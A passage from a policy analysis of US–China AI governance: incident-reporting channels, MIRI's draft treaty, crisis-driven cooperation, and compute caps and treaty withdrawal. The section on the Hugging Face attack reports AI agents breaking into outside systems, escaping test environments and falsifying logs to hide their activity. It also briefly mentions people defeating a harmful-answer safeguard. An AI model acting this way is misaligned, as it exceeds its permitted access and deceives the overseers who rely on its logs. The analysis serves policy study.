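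Trump announced the "joint guardrails" on 20 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them, or how they would apply. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), he also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Press reports show no further agreement between the two governments by early December. Their leaders had another chance to meet that month, at the G20 summit in Miami.

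### Who would report what to whom?

InfoCom reported after the September summit that the White House had not said when the incident channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for when the United States and China should have to tell each other about an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The United States would have had to tell China about the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's.

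Triolo adds that the channel would need dedicated technical staff, and that both governments must first require their own companies to report serious incidents. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lee and Hedlin, explains that each government currently lacks something it would need for this. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have such laws, but two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The September accord between the White House and leading developers does not require the developers to notify a regulator either. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator, and someone else would have to make its recommendations enforceable. CAISI, the federal centre that tests models,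 has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

The Chinese government has plenty of authority over its technology companies, but that authority is divided among the internet regulator, two ministries, the state planning commission and other agencies. Lee and Hedlin say that China has no central body like CAISI, that some agencies lack technical expertise, and that many of the best experts work at private institutes, which have no right to demand access to companies' models. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, so the government is at least considering using its authority.

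These gaps would matter even more for a compute cap. A government that learns about an accident from the newspapers would struggle to assure its rival that none of its companies had trained a model above the cap. But either government could close its own gaps without having to trust the other.

### MIRI's two-country council

MIRI's draft treaty describes a much more ambitious agreement. An Executive Council would govern it by unanimous consensus, with the United States and China as the only members at first, and perhaps permanently. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and update the technical thresholds. Its director could change an important threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

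Other countries would join later and accept the same limits with much less say. They would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Any training run above 10²² operations, which 100 H100s could finish in three days, would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, according to MIRI. A Japanese university could need two foreign governments' permission for a fairly modest project. Japan might accept such a demanding condition if it thought the alternative was catastrophe. The terms are still fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's in one respect, because the two leading powers would also have to obey the cap.

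A member accused of a violation would have five days to respond. If the council confirmed the violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the member give up hardware or call for sanctions. If any state tried to build superintelligence, members could restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas, go to the UN Security Council and, as a last resort, attack the facility. They would not have to enforce the ban on non-members, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others.

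These provisions look weakest against the two countries that matter most. The council must approve challenge inspections unanimously, so the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on the threat to start racing again.

That threat is more credible with two states than with ten. Suppose that when a state restrains its developers, it loses 10 and both states gain 6. If both restrain their developers, each gains 2 overall, and if neither does, each gets nothing. If one cheats, it gains 6 and the other loses 4. The victim then does better by ending its own restraint, whereas the nine honest states in the earlier example would have been tempted to forgive the cheat. Compared with mutual restraint, the cheat gains 4 a round until the victim notices, then loses 2 a round once both are racing. If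 detection takes one round, two rounds of renewed racing wipe out the gain. If detection takes six rounds, wiping out the gain takes twelve. A state that expects to win the race permanently before anyone notices has little reason to care about later rounds.

MIRI doesn't think the agreement needs every country at the start, because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else and chip production depends on a few companies. The two powers could stop most other countries from obtaining new chips. Unlike a club of middle powers, they could also punish a small state without much fear of retaliation. But other countries already have many chips. With a cap as low as MIRI's, the coalition would have to recruit or thoroughly monitor nearly every country with a thousand chips. Two members might be enough for some time if the cap were 10²⁷ operations.

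MIRI suggests that governments adopt these measures in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, share information about their most powerful systems and warn each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test verification methods together only after that, and other countries would join later. The incident channel would be part of the second stage, but the two governments have not announced the promise from the first.

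### Would the leader freeze its lead?

American officials say they want to win. "We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC in the interview where he announced the Shenzhen understanding. In the week of the summit, the United States also restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres and signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and India. A Chinese spokesperson responded to the declaration by objecting to closed, exclusive groupings.

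Bharath Reddy, a researcher at the Takshashila Institution in India, argues in The Indian Express (*US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*) that competition discourages companies and countries from being the first to hold back. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results in September may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

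It is difficult to design a limit that suits both the United States and China. If both accepted the same cap, a little above today's frontier, American developers would reach it first and the United States would then lose its lead as Chinese developers caught up, which might take seven or eight months on the estimates given earlier. If both countries instead froze their developers at their current levels, China would have to accept second place for as long as the agreement lasted.

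An equal cap might hurt the United States less than this suggests. It has received about seven times as much of the world's recent AI computing power as China, and a cap on training would not stop it from using that advantage to run more copies of permitted models. Countries that could get ahead also sometimes settle for parity. Before the naval treaty of 1922, the United States could have outbuilt the British navy but agreed to match it, partly because Congress did not want to pay for more battleships. However, private investors pay for most American AI, and they expect a profit.

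MIRI argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably be a catastrophe for whoever built it, so a lead isn't worth keeping. If both governments believed that, they could fairly easily justify an agreement to their own citizens, but neither acts as though it does. MIRI and the sceptics therefore disagree mostly about what governments could come to believe, and better treaty drafting won't settle that.

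Supporters of smaller deals reply that such deals build the capacity for larger ones. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for future cooperation. Reddy is pessimistic about limits but thinks the two countries could agree on incident reporting, common methods for testing models, and perhaps identity checks for users of models with dangerous cyber capabilities. An agreed test for hacking ability would be useful in any later treaty with a capability threshold.

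This reply is convincing when a small deal makes each government build something, such as a reporting law or a team that knows its counterparts. A promise to keep talking builds much less, as became clear when the Geneva channel disappeared. Trump could also reach an understanding with Xi that the next president ignores, whereas a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. This sequence is encouraging, but both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the fear it caused may have led to both.

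### Can a crisis break the deadlock?

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that governments may make rapid progress only after an AI crisis. Like Leicht, they think neither the United States nor China will accept an enforceable agreement under present conditions. A crisis would leave governments less time to decide, weaken those who usually block agreement, and make coordination look like the solution. They do not think crises are desirable, and they concede that past crises have not reliably produced good rules.

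Their first main case is the financial crash of 2007–08. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the Basel Committee agreed on stricter capital rules the following year. Both moved quickly because they could build on existing bodies. The United States also wanted action and had hosted the first summit of G20 leaders in November 2008. So the crash mobilised a power that was already prepared to lead. The urgency then faded, as long delays in applying the last Basel reforms show.

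In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with strengthening national cybersecurity agencies and clarifying what conduct by states is unacceptable. The attackers used a hacking tool that had apparently been stolen from the US National Security Agency, but the attack did not lead to a ban on such tools, and governments have continued to collect them. An AI accident could similarly persuade governments to improve their defences while they go on building the technology.

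They treat COVID-19 as a cautionary example because governments' response was so disjointed. Severity alone is evidently not enough to make states cooperate. The pandemic killed millions, far more than the other two crises, yet members of the World Health Organization (WHO) took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement. They adopted it without the United States and postponed the rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines.

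Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crisis responses work best when institutions, expertise and monitoring are already in place. COVID-19 fits this conclusion only partly, since the WHO was over 70 years old and its members already had a legal duty to report dangerous outbreaks. Rivalry probably explains some of the difference between the responses to COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. American and Chinese leaders blamed each other for the pandemic, while in 2008 both wanted the banking system to survive.

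The paper also mentions the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, which may be the most useful precedent. Within five months, governments negotiated a convention requiring states to notify others of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. The convention is a binding version of what the United States and China now say they want for AI, but it did not limit the number or size of reactors a country could build.

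Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for an AI crisis by drafting treaties, agreeing on red lines, and giving their AI safety institutes the authority to act when specified events occur. Drafting takes little effort and would save weeks in a crisis. Agreeing on red lines beforehand is harder, because the governments that would have to observe them still have their current reasons to refuse.

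### What followed the attack on Hugging Face?

The events of 2026 are a first test of whether a crisis can supply the missing leadership. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during what VOA describes as a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal. The Indian Express reported that agents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also escaped their tests and entered other organisations' systems.

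The table lists some of the main measures governments and companies took in the following months. Not all of them were responses to the attack alone.

| When (2026) | Who | What they did | Does it oblige anyone to do anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Chinese regulators and standards officials | Warned about models escaping test environments; issued a safety framework and a draft guide on developing agents | No; guidance only |
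| September | Amodei, Altman and other executives | Called for slower or more closely supervised development | No |
| September | 20 states and the European Commission | Signed the Call for Control | No |
| September | United States and China | Agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel | No published duty to report |
| September–December | White House and six companies | Signed an accord and set dates for internal controls | Companies largely set their own standards |
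| November | Six states, ten companies and four other organisations | Signed the Paris Call | No |
| November | Trump and Xi | Reached an understanding on military AI | Nothing in writing |

Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" is one of the more specific proposals. The Indian Express reports that he wants an independent evaluator inside each laboratory and checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. He also told the UN that Anthropic would slow development. These commitments from the head of a leading developer are useful, but Anthropic can reconsider them, and no law requires its competitors to do the same.

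Amodei also wants to preserve the American lead. He would block chip sales to China, stop theft of model weights, and restrict unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Combining these measures with a slowdown makes sense if one fears that China would race ahead while American companies paused. To Beijing, however, the combination looks like the freeze that leaves China in second place. On 14 September, when asked about his argument, China's foreign ministry complained of "threat narratives" and vicious competition but took no position on pacing.

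Signatories of the White House accord agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor might find that a company has ignored its own standards, but those standards don't have to prohibit any model.

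None of these measures legally required a developer to stop training or withhold a model. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but one member's demand does not show majority support. The United States did adopt a binding rule that month, restricting the AI computing that Chinese companies could use.

There is some evidence that trouble changes leaders' minds about AI. In September Trump wanted to leave AI where it was, but by late November he was saying that super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ reports that he said this while under pressure over growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. In the midterm elections, voters from both parties had also opposed unrestricted data-centre construction. A larger disaster might lead Trump to negotiate joint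 guardrails if small accidents and outages are enough to make him talk about them.

Defenders of the crisis argument can fairly say that the July attack was too small to test it, because the attack did far less damage than a pandemic or a financial crash. But they should say in advance how large a crisis would be enough to make governments act. Otherwise, they can explain any failure to act by saying that the crisis was not bad enough.

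A large crisis could also push governments away from a joint limit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC that attacks using AI come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. An American government that takes this view would probably respond to a devastating attack by a Chinese model with tighter chip controls and more money for its own developers. The Hugging Face attack was harder to blame on China because an American company's agents attacked another company based in the United States. A joint limit seems most likely after an accident that frightens both governments and that neither can blame on the other.

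The accident would also have to leave time to act. A treaty drafted in advance would be of little use if an AI system permanently escaped human control. A frightening but contained failure would give governments a much better chance to act, and they would respond faster if they already had a draft treaty with a duty to report, like the one agreed after Chernobyl. Middle powers could write that draft and pass their own reporting laws before Washington or Beijing was ready to sign.

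## What happens when a member wants to leave?

Governments that agreed to limit AI after a frightening accident might regret it a few years later, once voters have replaced their leaders or a country outside the agreement has started to catch up. Most security treaties let a member leave if it gives notice and says what has changed.

### How other agreements ended

| Agreement | Who left, and when | Notice required | Stated reason |
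|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | North Korea, 2003 | 3 months | American hostility and an IAEA resolution |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | United States, June 2002 | 6 months | Missile threats from terrorists and "rogue states" |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | United States, August 2019 | 6 months | Russian violations |
| New START | Nobody; it expired in February 2026 | 3 months to withdraw early | The United States wanted a treaty that included China |
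| Mine Ban Treaty | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, December 2025 to February 2026 | 6 months | The threat from Russia |

In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect. When it left in 2003, it claimed that one more day's notice was enough. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal. (His survey gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but the treaty requires three.) The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but they did not make it disarm.

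The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush said it "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" and withdrew the United States from it without asking the Senate for a vote. President Trump later withdrew from the Paris climate agreement, President Biden rejoined it, and Trump withdrew again. A government that makes a deal with Washington therefore has to consider whether the next president will want to stay in it.

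New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which they used in 2021. Inspections had stopped by then because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while NATO sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He promised to respect the limits anyway, and later offered to do so for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same.

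Trump did not take up the offer. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports. He pointed to China's growing arsenal and to Russia's tactical weapons, which New START did not limit.

Lewis and Stein (2026) write in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the two governments reportedly agreed to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. But in late September the Kremlin still complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday". On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister,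 Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to speak of a renewed dialogue on nuclear arms control, Lenta.ru reports.

Some older and more modest arrangements survive. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that the United States and Russia still follow several nuclear risk-reduction measures they negotiated during the cold war. One is an agreement to warn each other of certain missile launches. Governments can keep such measures even when relations are bad because they give up little by doing so.

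The five landmine withdrawals are the most relevant to a club of middle powers. The Baltic states filed their notices on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland would then be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours, according to Mail.ru.

Finland, which left the landmine ban in January, co-sponsored the September call for control of frontier AI, and Estonia and Latvia signed it. These governments generally support international rules, but all three left the ban when a hostile neighbour that had never accepted it became more threatening. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other members expressed regret, and that some wanted stronger language. They also rejected Ukraine's attempt to "suspend" the treaty, which has no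 provision for suspension and does not let a country withdraw during an armed conflict.

In three of the five cases, the governments that wanted to leave blamed countries the treaty did not bind: Iran and North Korea (ABM Treaty), China (New START), and Russia (the landmine ban). An AI club without the United States and China would be vulnerable to the same problem, because its members would have two powerful outsiders to worry about from the first day.

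But the table includes only agreements that somebody left or let lapse. Finke finds that no state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention or the Montreal Protocol, and North Korea is the only one to have left the NPT. The agreements that failed also lasted a long time by the standards of AI. The ABM Treaty was in force for 30 years, and half that would be ample time to study how to make advanced AI safe.

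### When should members raise a cap?

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specifies a goal that would end it once met. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. This omission matters little in a ban on biological weapons, since hardly anyone wants them back. But a compute cap would also hold back useful AI for as long as it lasted, so its members would want to know what conditions would allow them to raise it.

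Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a cap but that some weaker states remain outside. He judges possible conditions for raising it by four criteria, which he ranks in this order:

1. Accuracy: the condition reflects the real level of risk, even if companies try to manipulate it.
2. Sovereignty: a government that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
3. Verifiability: members can tell unambiguously whether the condition holds.
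4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked before.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the cap stays unless all members agree to end it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed period has passed | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events lead a member to withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| There have been no AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
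| States have created a single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparedness have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body has worked out the conditions | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. A few years without incidents would show that the permitted models were fairly safe, but would reveal little about the more powerful ones a higher cap would allow. Finke himself makes this objection and adds that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

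Progress in safety gets the best rating for accuracy, but members would struggle to write a test for it. Finke describes a system meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful answers. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat it, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result as proof of safety would have raised the cap too early.

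Finke therefore recommends that members impose the cap immediately and create an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing it. Members would have five years to agree on those conditions. If they failed, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Governments took similar steps to protect the ozone layer, but in the opposite order. They agreed to study it in 1985 and to restrict the chemicals that damage it in 1987. Finke's plan doesn't settle how to define safety, but the organisation would have several years of evidence about what research under a cap can achieve.

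### How much notice should a member give?

Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He imagines that an outsider has obtained enough chips to train a model at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members would then need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a frontier data centre that draws a gigawatt is 12 months, but one developer completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chooses four to be safe. In a study he cites of 86 international agreements, only about 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

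The calculation doesn't include the time it takes to notice the construction. Suppose a member that already has a data centre discovers the construction after two months and immediately gives four months' notice. It can then start a larger training run in month six.

| Outsider's construction time | When the member can start, compared with the outsider | Longest notice period that avoids a late start |
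|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months later | None |
| 4 months | 2 months later | 2 months |
| 12 months | 6 months earlier | 10 months |

A member that starts a training run after an outsider can still finish first if it has more chips. Suppose the outsider spends four months building a data center and then 145 days on a run the size of Grok 4's, using 100,000 chips. A member with twice as many chips could start its run two months after the outsider's and still finish about 12 days earlier. A four-month notice period is therefore reasonable if the cap is high and members have plenty of computing power. With a cap as low as MIRI's, an outsider could put 1,000 chips in an existing building and exceed the cap in a month, before any practical notice period had ended.

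A short notice period helps members that leave to defend themselves, but also those that leave to win the AI race. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI prioritizes the members that remain. It requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The state would remain subject to sabotage or attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

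It is hard to see who would make the United States surrender its chips if it left. Scher and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest stronger measures that members could add, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. Hosting the data centres would give middle powers some leverage, but only because the two great powers had agreed to it.

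In a club without those two powers, Finke's extraordinary event would already have happened. Few members would have frontier developers to release from the cap, so the bigger danger is that departing members would stop penalising outsiders. In the ten-state example with penalties, a full club could survive two departures, but a third would cause it to shrink to four members. Five states left the landmine ban within two months of each other, but with 166 members, that treaty could absorb the loss.

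### A fixed term, experts or individual withdrawal?

A fixed term is the easiest condition to check, and it reassures a government that doesn't want to give up AI's benefits forever. But developers could buy chips and prepare experiments for the day the cap expired, so a dangerous burst of progress might follow. A deadline also doesn't make governments negotiate. The United States and Russia knew for five years when New START would end and had nothing to replace it.

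Expert assessments could reflect the danger better than a fixed schedule. Finke considers a council that would estimate the risk of catastrophe with and without the agreement, but warns that governments might reject its answer. A government might, for example, care more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or accept a risk that the council considered too high. Members would more readily accept a council that only advised them than one with the final say, but they could ignore the advice.

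Letting each government decide for itself whether to leave makes joining less frightening, but one departure can, in practice, end the agreement for everyone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made this explicit: if one member gave notice, the treaty ended for all five powers. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later. An AI agreement might end the same way even without such a clause, because if China left to train larger models, the United States would probably follow.

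Members can combine all three, as Finke partly does, but they must still decide what happens if they disagree. Under Finke's plan the cap ends unless they agree to something else, so the most impatient member has the strongest position. MIRI's draft lasts indefinitely, and the United States and China must both consent to any amendment, which favours the more cautious of the two. A government's choice between these defaults will depend on whether it fears dangerous AI more than a permanent ban on useful AI.

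### Keeping the cap up to date

Finke mainly discusses how to raise a cap, but members would also have to lower it as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, as assumed earlier, a cap left unchanged for Finke's five-year term would end up permitting models that take 243 times as much computing to train today. The agreement would become far more permissive before his organisation had finished deciding when that was safe.

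If members could lower the cap only by unanimous agreement, the limit would therefore weaken over time. A member that wanted a looser limit could reject every reduction, as Russia has rejected new controls at Wassenaar, and wait for better algorithms to make the existing cap less restrictive. It could do this without proposing a change, persuading other members, or violating the treaty.

MIRI's draft is meant to avoid the problem by separating technical changes from political ones. Its technical body would test models trained within the limits to measure how capable a given amount of computing can make them. It could then change the thresholds unless the Executive Council vetoed the change. If a veto also required consensus, neither the United States nor China could block a reduction alone. A review conference would meet only every three years, too seldom to keep the cap up to date if the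 technical body did nothing.

Members could also agree in the treaty to lower the cap every year unless they vote to stop. A country that wanted a looser cap would then have to find allies. But if efficiency improved more slowly than expected, the cap would gradually forbid models that the members had meant to allow.

Members could also tighten the cap by majority vote. Under the Montreal Protocol, if members fail to reach consensus, they can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries. The change binds even those that voted against it. For AI, though, an outvoted United States or China could give its four months' notice and leave, so the majority could tighten the cap only as far as the members with frontier developers would tolerate.
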